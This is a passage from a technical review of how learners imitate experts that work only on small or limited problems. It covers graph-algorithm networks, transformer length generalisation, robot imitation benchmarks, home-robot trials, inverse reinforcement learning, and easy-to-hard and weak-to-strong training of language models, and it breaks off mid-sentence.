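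A shortcut need not be worse than the expert's method. For example, counting how many other items are smaller than each item also sorts a list of any length correctly. But the networks' shortcuts do not seem to work at every length, because four of the five types of network that Veličković and colleagues tested scored at most 40% on sorting 64 items.

### Limiting a network to a few states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, made it much harder for a network to deviate from the algorithm. After every step, their network must put each node and edge into one of a small, fixed number of states, such as "reached" and "not reached". Each node takes information from exactly one neighbour per step, instead of a blend of all of them. Numbers such as road lengths are stored separately from these states. The network can compare them and trigger operations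 that copy or add them, but it does not have to learn arithmetic.

They trained it on six algorithms with graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600. The test graphs had few edges, so the number of neighbours per node grew much less than in CLRS-30. It got every node right on all six algorithms at every size. The table shows results on four of these tasks for the Pointer Graph Network, which had the best average in the original CLRS tests. Each cell gives the share of nodes that network got right, then the share of graphs with no mistakes.

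| Task | 16 nodes | 160 nodes | 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% / 100% | 99.6% / 66% | 98.5% / 0% |
| Shortest paths | 99.3% / 90% | 92.0% / 0% | 84.5% / 0% |
| Cheapest joining network | 96.4% / 70% | 75.6% / 0% | 66.8% / 0% |
| Depth-first search | 82.0% / 20% | 26.9% / 0% | 23.1% / 0% |

In the first row, how well the behaviour seems to transfer depends heavily on the measure. A score of 98.5% is close to perfect, but it means an average of 24 mistakes in a graph of 1,600 nodes.

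Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every case for the discrete network instead of relying on tests alone. Breadth-first search needs only two states for nodes and two for edges, and a node's next state depends on its own state and the message it receives, so there are few enough combinations to check them all. They also checked how each node chooses its neighbour, and concluded that the network is correct on graphs of any size. This meets the condition for certain transfer described earlier, which could not be met for a robot with 282 billion possible views.

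Without hints showing the expert's working, the network never learned breadth-first search perfectly, even on validation data. A network with k states tended to use them to number the nodes by their distance from the start, a rule that works on small graphs but fails on large ones, where nodes can be more than k steps away. With hints, the network learned a step that it could repeat. The discrete states were also essential, since a version without them did no better than ordinary networks.

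Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the method to sorting. After training on lists of 16 numbers, their network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. But they had to add supervision about whether the item being inserted still had to move, and without it the network failed even on lists of 16. They therefore ask how much of an algorithm one has to build into a network before it can learn the rest.

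This method has two drawbacks when the expert works only in a limited domain. First, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network did not decide when to stop. In the tests, the number of steps came from running the real algorithm on the same graph, which is impossible if the expert cannot handle that graph. Second, a network that copies an algorithm exactly also inherits its running time. People most want to replace a slow expert on optimisation problems that can be solved quickly only by approximation. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), which presents a rival method based on behavioural cloning, reports that the discrete network does not generalise well to these problems.

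### Better results without the working

Recent results from CLRS-30 suggest that copying the expert's working does not always help. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report an average score of 96.6% on problems larger than those in training, about twice the averages of 2022. Their network stores information about every pair of nodes rather than single nodes. It updates the information for the pair (i, k) by combining the information for (i, j) and (j, k), for every possible j. For example, if there is a route from i to j and another from j to k, there must be one from i to k.

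Training without hints improved the results on most of the 30 algorithms. The version without hints also generalised better in tests on inputs of up to 256 items. Yu and colleagues thus got most of the benefit of a repeatable step from the network's design, without using the expert's working.

The results for the discrete network and FloydNet are compatible if the benefit of copying an expert's working depends on how well that working suits the learner. The discrete network's states correspond directly to those of the algorithm, so the hints specify exactly what it should store. FloydNet processes all pairs at once, and hints that make it follow a sequential algorithm may prevent it from using a more natural method. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has trained both networks on the same hints under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues' design also required considerable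 insight into how graph algorithms work, and an expert's working may be more useful where nobody has such insight.

### Longer sums and sequences

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, face the same problem when they train on short sequences and then have to process longer ones. In addition problems, for example, a learner that writes the answer from left to right must take every column into account before it writes the first digit, because 4,999 + 2,000 begins with a 6 while 4,999 + 2,001 begins with a 7.

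In right-to-left addition, each digit of the answer depends only on one digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1. Short sums can cover all 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so a learner that masters these can in principle add numbers of any length. But it also has to find the right two digits in a long input, and a transformer trained on 10-digit sums has had no practice finding the 30th digit.

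According to *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if a sufficiently simple program for the task exists in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The conjecture, which remains unproven, is a version of the idea that the right rule must be easy for the learner to express.

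More data or a larger network may not help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) summarises growing evidence that in many cases neither is the deciding factor, and that success varies from task to task for reasons that remain unclear. By contrast, language models' error on familiar kinds of text usually falls predictably as the models grow.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) proves a guarantee under strict conditions. If two transformers have fixed numerical precision and agree on every input up to a certain length C, they agree on inputs of all lengths. This is because a network with limited precision has a limited range of internal states, so if a rule g differs at all from the right rule f, the difference must appear by length C. For these networks, the earlier argument that g can match f on all small problems and fail on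 large ones therefore applies only when the small problems are shorter than C.

The guarantee is of little direct use if C is longer than anything the expert can solve. Agreement on every input is also a demanding condition, since there are ten billion strings of ten digits alone. The paper also derives guarantees for limited samples, and its subtitle, "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", suggests that when an expert becomes slow as problems grow, it may be better to spend its time on a few of the largest problems it can solve than on many small ones.

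Training can also extend the range in stages. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer to add short numbers, had it add slightly longer ones, and retrained it on its own answers, repeating the process until it reached the desired length. This resembles the leapfrogging that Groshev and colleagues tried with round trips, and carries the same risk that errors build up from one stage to the next.

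### How long the chain can get

Copying the working increases the number of predictions. Suppose breadth-first search takes k steps to reach a goal k cells away and another k to trace the path back. The procedure-cloning agent predicts every step of a new search before each move, so a path of 50 cells requires 2 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 2,550 predictions, compared with 50 for plain cloning. Yang and colleagues call this extra computation a major limitation.

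Each prediction can also be wrong, so errors can compound within a single decision, as they do over the steps of a long task. But Yang and colleagues found that on mazes of 16 by 16 cells, the accumulated error became negligible once the learner had trained on at least ten mazes. A wrong mark in a dead end usually does no harm, and the agent may recover from a bad move because it searches again before the next one.

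Discrete states prevent small errors from adding up. If the network's output is slightly off, choosing the nearest permitted state removes the error before the next step. A chain of any length then stays correct, provided the network chooses the right state every time. The results on 1,600 nodes show that this is possible for simple algorithms.

Another approach is to keep each stretch of working short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes transformers that solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out their working and periodically summarising it. Each stretch is about as long in the tests as it was in training, although the total working differs by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this much easier than generalising to longer inputs, which it says remains hard to do reliably when the inputs are much longer. Summarising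 helps with problems that need more steps, but a bigger grid would still make each stretch longer than any in training.

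## Physical tasks shown in one setting and tested in another

Demonstrating a physical task takes a person's time and a real place, unlike running a textbook algorithm. Someone who folds towels well could do so in any home but may record demonstrations in only one. The restriction then comes from where the demonstrations were recorded, rather than from limits on the expert's time, information or ability.

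### Changing one thing at a time

Toyer, Shah and colleagues measured the effect of changing the setting between demonstration and test in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020). In their eight tasks, a simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat, square workspace, and most involve pushing coloured blocks. The robot may have to line the blocks up, sort them into clusters by shape, or push out the one block whose colour does not match the region it is in. The researchers demonstrated each task by controlling the robot with a keyboard, always from the same starting arrangement. Each learner trained on ten demonstrations, and the tests then changed the arrangement in different ways.

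The two main methods were behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the learner practises in the demonstration setting while a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner gets more reward when the two are harder for this network to distinguish.

A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstration scores 1. The table gives averages over the six tasks in which the number of blocks can change.

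| What changed | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Positions, by up to 5% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Shapes | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Colours | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Positions, completely | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Number of blocks, with positions, colours and shapes | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Everything | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The row for the number of blocks is the closest to a test of size, but it is weak evidence about size because that test also moved the blocks, and moving them alone brought cloning down to 0.09. Some learners just repeated a movement. In the task with the mismatched block, for example, the robot always drove in a similar forward arc, wherever it started.

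How much a learner must adapt to a change depends on the task. Shape is irrelevant to pushing out the mismatched block, and GAIL's score on that task barely fell when the shapes changed (0.99 to 0.97). When the task was to sort blocks by shape, the same change meant that blocks belonged in different clusters, and the score fell from 0.44 to 0.01. Some learners also froze or drove the wrong way when a block had a new colour, even where colour was irrelevant to the task.

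Toyer and colleagues tried several standard remedies, including augmentation, which adds copies of the training images that are slightly shifted, rotated, recoloured or blurred with noise. Averaged over the tasks that allow each change, augmentation raised cloning's score from 0.37 to 0.56 when objects had moved by up to 5%, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 when they had moved completely. Training one network on all eight tasks lowered cloning's score on new colours from 0.39 to 0.30, perhaps because the network used colour to recognise the task.

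They conclude that such remedies produce narrow perceptual invariances, but not the different behaviour that some tests require. Augmentation, for example, pairs each altered image with the original action, so it can teach a learner what to ignore but not when to act differently.

Camera view changed behaviour in one simple task, driving into a coloured region. With the image centred on the robot, learners tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. GAIL scored 0.71 on new positions with this view and 0.08 with a fixed view of the workspace. On new colours, however, the fixed view led to a higher score, 0.95 compared with 0.40.

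A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) objected that the benchmark tests robust imitation rather than imitation itself. The reviewer argued that standard methods assume the test environment matches the one in the demonstrations, so "of course" they fail when it changes. The reviewer also asked for more methods. In the published version, Toyer and colleagues call the problem "robust imitation learning" throughout, include two further methods and thank the reviewers for clarifying the distinction. The reviewer raised the score after Toyer and colleagues responded, but still wanted a fuller case for the benchmark.

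The objection is right that the low scores don't show a fault in these methods, which were designed for another purpose. But anyone who copies an expert that works only in a limited domain needs robustness that these methods don't guarantee. A fairer complaint would be that ten demonstrations from one arrangement leave the task ambiguous. Toyer and colleagues chose the arrangements so that a person watching could work out the goal, but the networks began without a person's lifetime of experience with objects.

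### Hiding a block from the expert

In *BlockPuzzle*, Zhao and Liu (2018) used an expert that could not handle the larger problem. The expert was a policy, trained by RL, that moved a simulated robot arm to push a blue block and a green block into contact. Its input was a list of numbers describing the arm and the two blocks. The learner had to do the same task with a third, grey block on the table.

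Zhao and Liu deleted the grey block's numbers from the list before asking the expert for advice. The expert then acted as if there were only two blocks, while the learner received the full list. DAgger needs this kind of reduction on large problems.

The expert controlled the arm at first and gradually handed over to the learner. At time t, the probability that the expert was in control was

β = β₀ + (1 − β₀) · e^(−t/t₀),

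with β₀ set to 0 and t₀ to 50. If t counts epochs, the rounds into which they divided training, the expert was always in control at the start, 37% of the time after 50 epochs, 14% after 100 and 2% after 200. As the expert withdrew, the learner relied more on a reward for bringing the coloured blocks together.

The problem also became harder as training went on. At first the coloured blocks were close to the arm and the grey one was far from both, so it didn't matter that the expert didn't know about it. Each time the success rate passed 70%, the coloured blocks could start further apart and the grey block nearer to them. Eventually the grey block sometimes lay between them, and the expert failed because it still tried to push one coloured block towards the other.

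Zhao and Liu tested the policies on ordinary three-block problems and on a harder set in which the grey block always started midway between the other two.

| Policy | Ordinary problems | Grey block midway |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained with two blocks | 44% | 24% |
| Learner, guided by the expert and then by reward | 64% | 40% |
| RL with three blocks and no expert | 97% | 90% |

The learner did better than its expert but needed the expert's help. With the same RL method and no expert, it barely got past the first level of difficulty in 200 epochs. Even with the expert, it never learned to go around the grey block and could end up pushing all three blocks off the table.

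Here the expert knew less than the learner, which is the reverse of the imitation gap. The expert's actions never depended on the grey block, so a learner that copied the expert perfectly would ignore the block too. The learner could learn to avoid the block only from the reward, but it failed to do so.

The policy in the last row used a different RL method from the learner's and ran on 20 processor cores. On two cores, that method could not pass the first level either, while the guided learner did about as well as on 20. The expert's help therefore greatly reduced the computing needed, but was unnecessary when enough was available.

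A solver gives good advice only when the objects hidden from it do not affect the right action. If it plans for five trains while the program hides the other 195, its advice may be sound on a quiet stretch of track but could cause a deadlock at a crowded junction, where the learner most needs help.

### More places or more demonstrations

A person can usually demonstrate a task in more than one place, so they must decide how best to use a limited number of demonstrations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They trained a separate policy for each task by behavioural cloning and tested each policy only in places or with objects it had not been trained on.

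In the main experiments, a robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug or place a computer mouse on its pad. Adding places and objects kept improving the results, while adding demonstrations in the same places soon made little difference. With 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place (400, 800 and 1,600 in total). Recording demonstrations with several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but hardly at all when there were 16.

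Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place. They tried this on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for these two tasks in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, success rates for the four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5%.

The remaining failures would be expensive to remove. Lin and colleagues fitted a power law,

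1 − S = β · Nᵅ,

where S is the score (at most 1), N is the number of place-object pairs, and α is negative. For the computer mouse, the score with 32 pairs was about 0.93. The formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many. They fitted it to only six points and have not tested this prediction.

The policy also benefited from variety beyond the 32 places, because its image network had already learned from a large collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained an identical network from scratch on the demonstrations for pouring water, the score was 0.03 instead of 0.90. It was zero when they used the pretrained network without adjusting it to the task. The demonstrations thus succeeded by adapting a network that could already interpret images of unfamiliar rooms, an advantage that the learners in MAGICAL did not have.

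None of these tests made the task larger. The robot still folded one towel with one fold, so the results support transfer to new surroundings but not to more objects or longer tasks.

Scenes in crowd simulations can be made larger. In *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation* (2019), Qiao, Zhou and colleagues trained simulated walkers to imitate a rule-based expert, then placed them in different scenes, such as evacuations and bottlenecks. One set of training data consisted of many small scenes representing the encounters a walker is likely to have with other people and obstacles. They report that varied encounters in training reduced collisions in new scenes. This fits the argument for local policies, since a dense crowd may consist largely of encounters that small scenes can contain. Qiao and colleagues also found that behavioural cloning generally did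 better than the more complex GAIL. GAIL did better in most of the MAGICAL tests, so neither method is reliably better at transfer.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Companies have since applied the same idea on a much larger scale. One example is *π0.5* (2025), subtitled "a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization". A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

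Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the most extensive recent test in homes not used in training. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots worked "without any new training". The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They had practised these tasks elsewhere, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

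The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, as the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Their model, Helix 2.5, was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. A model with the same hardware and task data but without that first training succeeded in 9% of trials. No single test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, so most of the gain seems to have come from data about other activities.

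It is harder to say how much the unfamiliar homes contributed to the 44% of trials that failed, because the reports give no success rate for the same model in homes where it had trained. The one indirect comparison is with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate there with half as much adaptation data. If the tasks were equally hard, many of the failures may have come from the difficulty of the work rather than the change of home.

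These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News notes in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Market Business News reports that Figure itself does not consider general humanoid robotics solved. 1X, a rival company, offers buyers of its NEO home robot remote supervision by a person for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This amounts to calling in the expert whenever the learner faces something unfamiliar, which is possible only because a person can do the housework that the robot cannot.

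A large and varied training set also makes it harder to design a fair test. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reports that its model π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial two-armed robot in 80% of attempts. The model's training data included folding, but not with that robot. The company says experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with the same robot.

Physical Intelligence's example of a new task was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed on its own and succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, found that the training data included a video of another robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company considers these recordings quite different from its test, but concedes that with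 so much data it is hard to be certain which tasks are new. A vast collection of household recordings has no boundary as clear as the one between five-train demonstrations and a problem with two hundred trains.

### Inferring what the expert is trying to achieve

All these methods try to make a policy work in more settings. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains a new policy on that reward in the new setting.

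*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the advantage of learning a reward with drivers in a road network. Suppose there are 1,000 junctions with three roads leading out of each. The expert's turns depend on the destination, so a table that rates every road from every junction needs 3,000 entries for one destination and three million for all of them. A reward that describes how much drivers like or dislike each road, for example because it is steep or narrow, also has 3,000 entries, but it works for every destination because a program can calculate the best route from it.

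A common way to infer a reward is to set up a contest:

min over π, max over f: J(expert, f) − J(π, f).

J(π, f) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function f. Training alternates between finding an f under which the expert does much better than the learner and adjusting the learner's policy to close the gap. When no f separates the two, the learner behaves like the expert.

GAIL is a contest of this kind, but it changes the policy only slightly after each change in f. The final reward may therefore distinguish the expert from an almost fully trained learner but be useless for training a new policy. Sapora and colleagues found that new policies trained on such rewards did far worse than the expert even in the original setting. They made the rewards more reliable by keeping all the learner's past attempts as training data, averaging five reward networks and occasionally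 restarting the learner from scratch.

They then added a second term to speed up later training. It assigns every situation s a value Φ(s) and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the learner's reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the values along the path are −3, −2, −1 and 0. Each step towards the goal then adds 1, and a correction at the end of the run subtracts 3. The total reward is the same as without the extra term, so the best policy doesn't change, but the learner gets earlier feedback on whether it is moving in the right direction.

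The tests used simulated walking robots and 100 demonstrations from an expert. One test replaced the robot's choice with a random action 5% of the time, and the other changed the lengths of its limbs and the ranges of its joints. EvIL, the complete method, did better than behavioural cloning in both. Cloning's performance fell most when the limbs changed, which is unsurprising because a movement that suits a long leg may topple a robot with a short one. The inferred reward depended only on the situations the expert reached, not on the actions it took, so it could still be useful for a different body.

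EvIL's policy was trained in the new setting from the beginning, while the cloned policy had no practice there. The comparison therefore shows what practice with an inferred reward can achieve, not that the reward transfers without that practice. Finding the values Φ also takes a lot of computation. Sapora and colleagues tried 64 candidates in each of 300 rounds and partly trained a policy to judge each one, for a total of 19,200 partial training runs. They accept that the effort of doing this in the real world would probably outweigh the savings, and recommend the method where a simulator is reasonably accurate and takes little compute to run.

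Inferring the reward from a limited-domain expert is attractive because nobody has to consult the expert in the larger setting. But this is unnecessary when the reward is already known, as when the goal is to reduce train delays or shorten a delivery route. It is more useful for tasks such as tidying a room, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula.

There is little evidence for such tasks. Toyer and colleagues had already criticised earlier studies for testing inferred rewards on simulated walking robots, because the goal is usually just to run forward. EvIL's tests also use this type of task, and they changed the robot's body or control, not the objects around it or their number. A reward learned from one arrangement of blocks could overfit to that arrangement just as a policy can.

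One result in MAGICAL may reflect this problem. Apprenticeship learning, one of the additional methods, builds its reward from features of the demonstration images. Even without a change of setting, it scored 0.51 on driving into a region and almost zero on the other seven tasks. Toyer and colleagues suspect the features were inadequate, because in some tasks they could not represent situations far from those the expert had visited.

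## Language models taught on problems people can solve

Someone who has demonstrated towel folding in only one home could record more demonstrations in another, but a limit on a person's ability is harder to overcome. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even PhD holders and PhD students can get up to 40% of highly specialised physics problems wrong.

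This affects how people can train language models, which are networks that predict text. A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, which is called pretraining. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, often on answers that people have written or rated. If these answers are reliable only up to some difficulty, developers can train the model on the easier problems and hope that it also does well on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

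### Hard for people and hard for models

A question has no obvious size, unlike a railway map, which has a definite number of cells. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty. Six, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps in the solution, reflect how hard a question is for people. The seventh is how badly smaller language models predict the answer. Models did worse on harder questions by nearly every measure, but the measures often disagreed about which questions were hard.

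Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, relied entirely on models' results. They took the published scores of more than 4,000 language models on each of six collections of questions and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

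fits the results as well as possible. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is higher by 2.

The resulting difficulties were only weakly related to the human measures. Counting, for example, is easy for people but can be hard for a language model. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for the model in one collection of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

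When the expert is a person, a problem's difficulty for people determines whether the expert can label it correctly, and its difficulty for the model determines how much the model still has to learn. A college question that the expert cannot answer may be easy for the model.

### Easy examples, hard tests

Hase and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-70b, a pretrained model without fine-tuning. In most experiments they left the network unchanged and simply placed eight or ten solved questions before the new one, a method called in-context learning. They compared easy examples with hard ones and with no examples at all. If E, H and U are the model's accuracies on hard questions in these three cases, the share of the gap recovered is

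(E − U) / (H − U).

Suppose the model gets 40% of hard questions right without examples, 60% with hard examples and 55% with easy ones. The easy examples then recover 15 of the 20 points that hard examples add, or 75%.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
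| General knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples usually recover 70% to 100% of the gap. The estimates support this, but only the first is precise, partly because the gap can be small. On the high-school and college questions together, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%, so an error of a few points in any of the three accuracies changes the share recovered a lot.

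The share also fell as the examples became easier. On college questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples 57%.

Easy examples can even be the better choice when the expert makes mistakes. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training questions, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on the easy questions did better on hard tests than models trained on the hard ones. An expert who is unreliable above a certain difficulty may therefore do better to leave harder questions unlabelled than to guess.

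### Training a judge instead of a solver

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used easy problems to train an evaluator, a model that scores solutions. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained both the evaluator and the generator, the model that writes solutions, on levels 1 to 3, and included levels 4 and 5 in the test. The best evaluator learned to predict whether each step of a solution was correct and whether the final answer was correct.

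Weighted voting is one way to use the evaluator. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, while two give 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6. A majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15 by 1.3 to 0.5. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a generator with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of the whole test. A majority vote among 256 solutions gave 46%.

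Evaluators also helped with programming problems. Sun and colleagues trained a generator and an evaluator on introductory problems and tested them on problems at the level of job interviews. A single attempt passed all the checks on 3.3% of these problems, while the attempt the evaluator chose from 16 passed on 10.7%. An evaluator can only choose from the generator's attempts, and in a separate measurement at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 18.3% of the problems.

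The evaluator can also provide the reward for RL on hard problems, for which the learner has no answers. The next table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter generator that started from one of two collections of model-written solutions, which stood in for human demonstrations. In the last row, the program still checked the final answers to easy problems.

| Training | First collection: levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Second collection: levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
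|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on easy problems only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then RL on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then RL on all problems with known answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Then RL on all problems with the evaluator | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The evaluator, trained only on easy problems, was a better guide than the correct answers to the hard ones. This may be because it scores individual steps, whereas checking the final answer gives no credit for a solution that is nearly right. But most of the benefit was on the easy levels. On the roughly 260 hard problems in the test, the improvement over imitation was about seven problems with the first collection and three with the second.

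Plain imitation had also transferred fairly well. With the second collection, a generator trained on easy solutions solved 14.9% of the hard problems, compared with 15.3% for one trained on hard solutions and 13.7% for one trained on both.

### Why judging might transfer further

For many problems, checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once is NP-complete, but checking a proposed trip only requires following it and ticking off the nodes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can reliably give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones without being able to generate correct solutions efficiently.

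Step-by-step checking also resembles a local policy. Someone who can write only five-line proofs may be unable to write a 30-line proof, yet each of its lines may follow from earlier ones by a familiar rule. An evaluator that has learned these rules can apply them to longer solutions, while a generator also has to choose valid steps that lead towards a solution. Sun and colleagues found signs that evaluators learn to check steps even when trained only on whether final answers are correct. The judgements of an evaluator trained this way agreed more closely with those of an evaluator trained on individual steps than with the correctness of the answers.

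The argument fails if a hard problem requires a kind of step that never occurs in easy ones, such as applying a theorem the evaluator has not learned. Longer solutions also give the evaluator more chances to miss an error. Weighted voting helped more on harder problems, and Sun and colleagues infer from this that evaluators transfer better than generators. But majority votes are wrong more often on hard problems, so an evaluator also has more errors to correct. A more direct test would compare evaluators trained on easy problems with evaluators trained on hard ones, using the same set of solutions to hard problems.

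### Later studies find narrower transfer

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six collections into ten equal groups by how hard the problems were for models. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. Accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model without fine-tuning. On one collection of exam questions, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training only on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

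Kordi and colleagues suggest that Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues overestimated transfer, because human measures put many questions that are easy for models into the "hard" group. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, which left less room for easy examples to improve them. On a collection of school science questions that Hase and colleagues also used, hardly any training group made a difference to any test group. Kordi and colleagues also measured improvement over no training, rather than the improvement from easy examples as a share of the improvement from hard ones. That share can be large even when easy examples help only a little, if hard examples would also have helped little.

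The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training on 802 easier instances of planning and similar tasks. Every method except plain fine-tuning on solutions improved performance on harder instances, and an RL method called GRPO did best. GRPO scores each answer against others to the same problem, much as ResizeCO does with tours. Accuracy still fell steadily as the instances became more complex. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) found a similar decline when language models trained by RL were given Sokoban puzzles with more boxes than in training.

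In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which transfer fails. One of their methods was a probe, a weighted sum of a language model's internal values that is meant to indicate whether a statement is true. They trained the probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could pick out the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Other methods used no labels.

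Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the methods had to judge whether politicians' statements and similar claims were true. Nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on easy statements, tracked a statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. As with the brake lamp in the train driver's cab, the learner had relied on the wrong cue. The easy training data were facts about numbers, which have no political leaning, so the probe could not learn from them to ignore political leaning.

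The methods' confidence was also roughly as high on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable in all their tests, but they did not test fine-tuning, and they describe some of their data as unrealistic.

### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

Llama-2-70b solved 5% of the arithmetic word problems without examples and 56% with eight. Eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must have acquired most of the skill in pretraining. Hase and colleagues likewise think that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new skills. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format as the test questions. Results still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the examples did more than show the model what an answer should look like.

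Language models' earlier training is the main difficulty in using such studies as evidence about limited-domain experts. A policy copied from five-train schedules has no source of information about two hundred trains, but a language model shown ten high-school questions has probably also been trained on college textbooks, written by experts who are not limited to high-school material. It may even have been trained on the test questions and their answers, which Hase and colleagues say they could not rule out.

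*Unsupervised elicitation* shows that the labels may contribute little. It uses no labels from people and instead searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 80% accuracy on a task at which people reach an estimated 60%, which matches training on the correct labels. The same method did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's earlier training favoured this arbitrary preference.

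Elicitation is still valuable if the model already has the skill people need. But success on college questions does not show that easy examples would help with problems nobody has solved. To tell whether easy examples teach a skill or only elicit one the model already has, researchers would need hard problems whose methods do not appear in the pretraining text. Questions written after pretraining would rule out memorised answers, but the model could still have learned the methods during pretraining.

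### When the expert labels the hard problems wrongly

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are correct but cover only easy problems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead studied a supervisor that also labels the hard problems and gets some of them wrong. A person who cannot tell which problems are too hard for them would produce labels like these.

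A small language model played the part of the person. Burns and colleagues trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on these labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find the best result it could achieve. Their measure of success is similar to that of Hase and colleagues, but starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead of the untrained model's:

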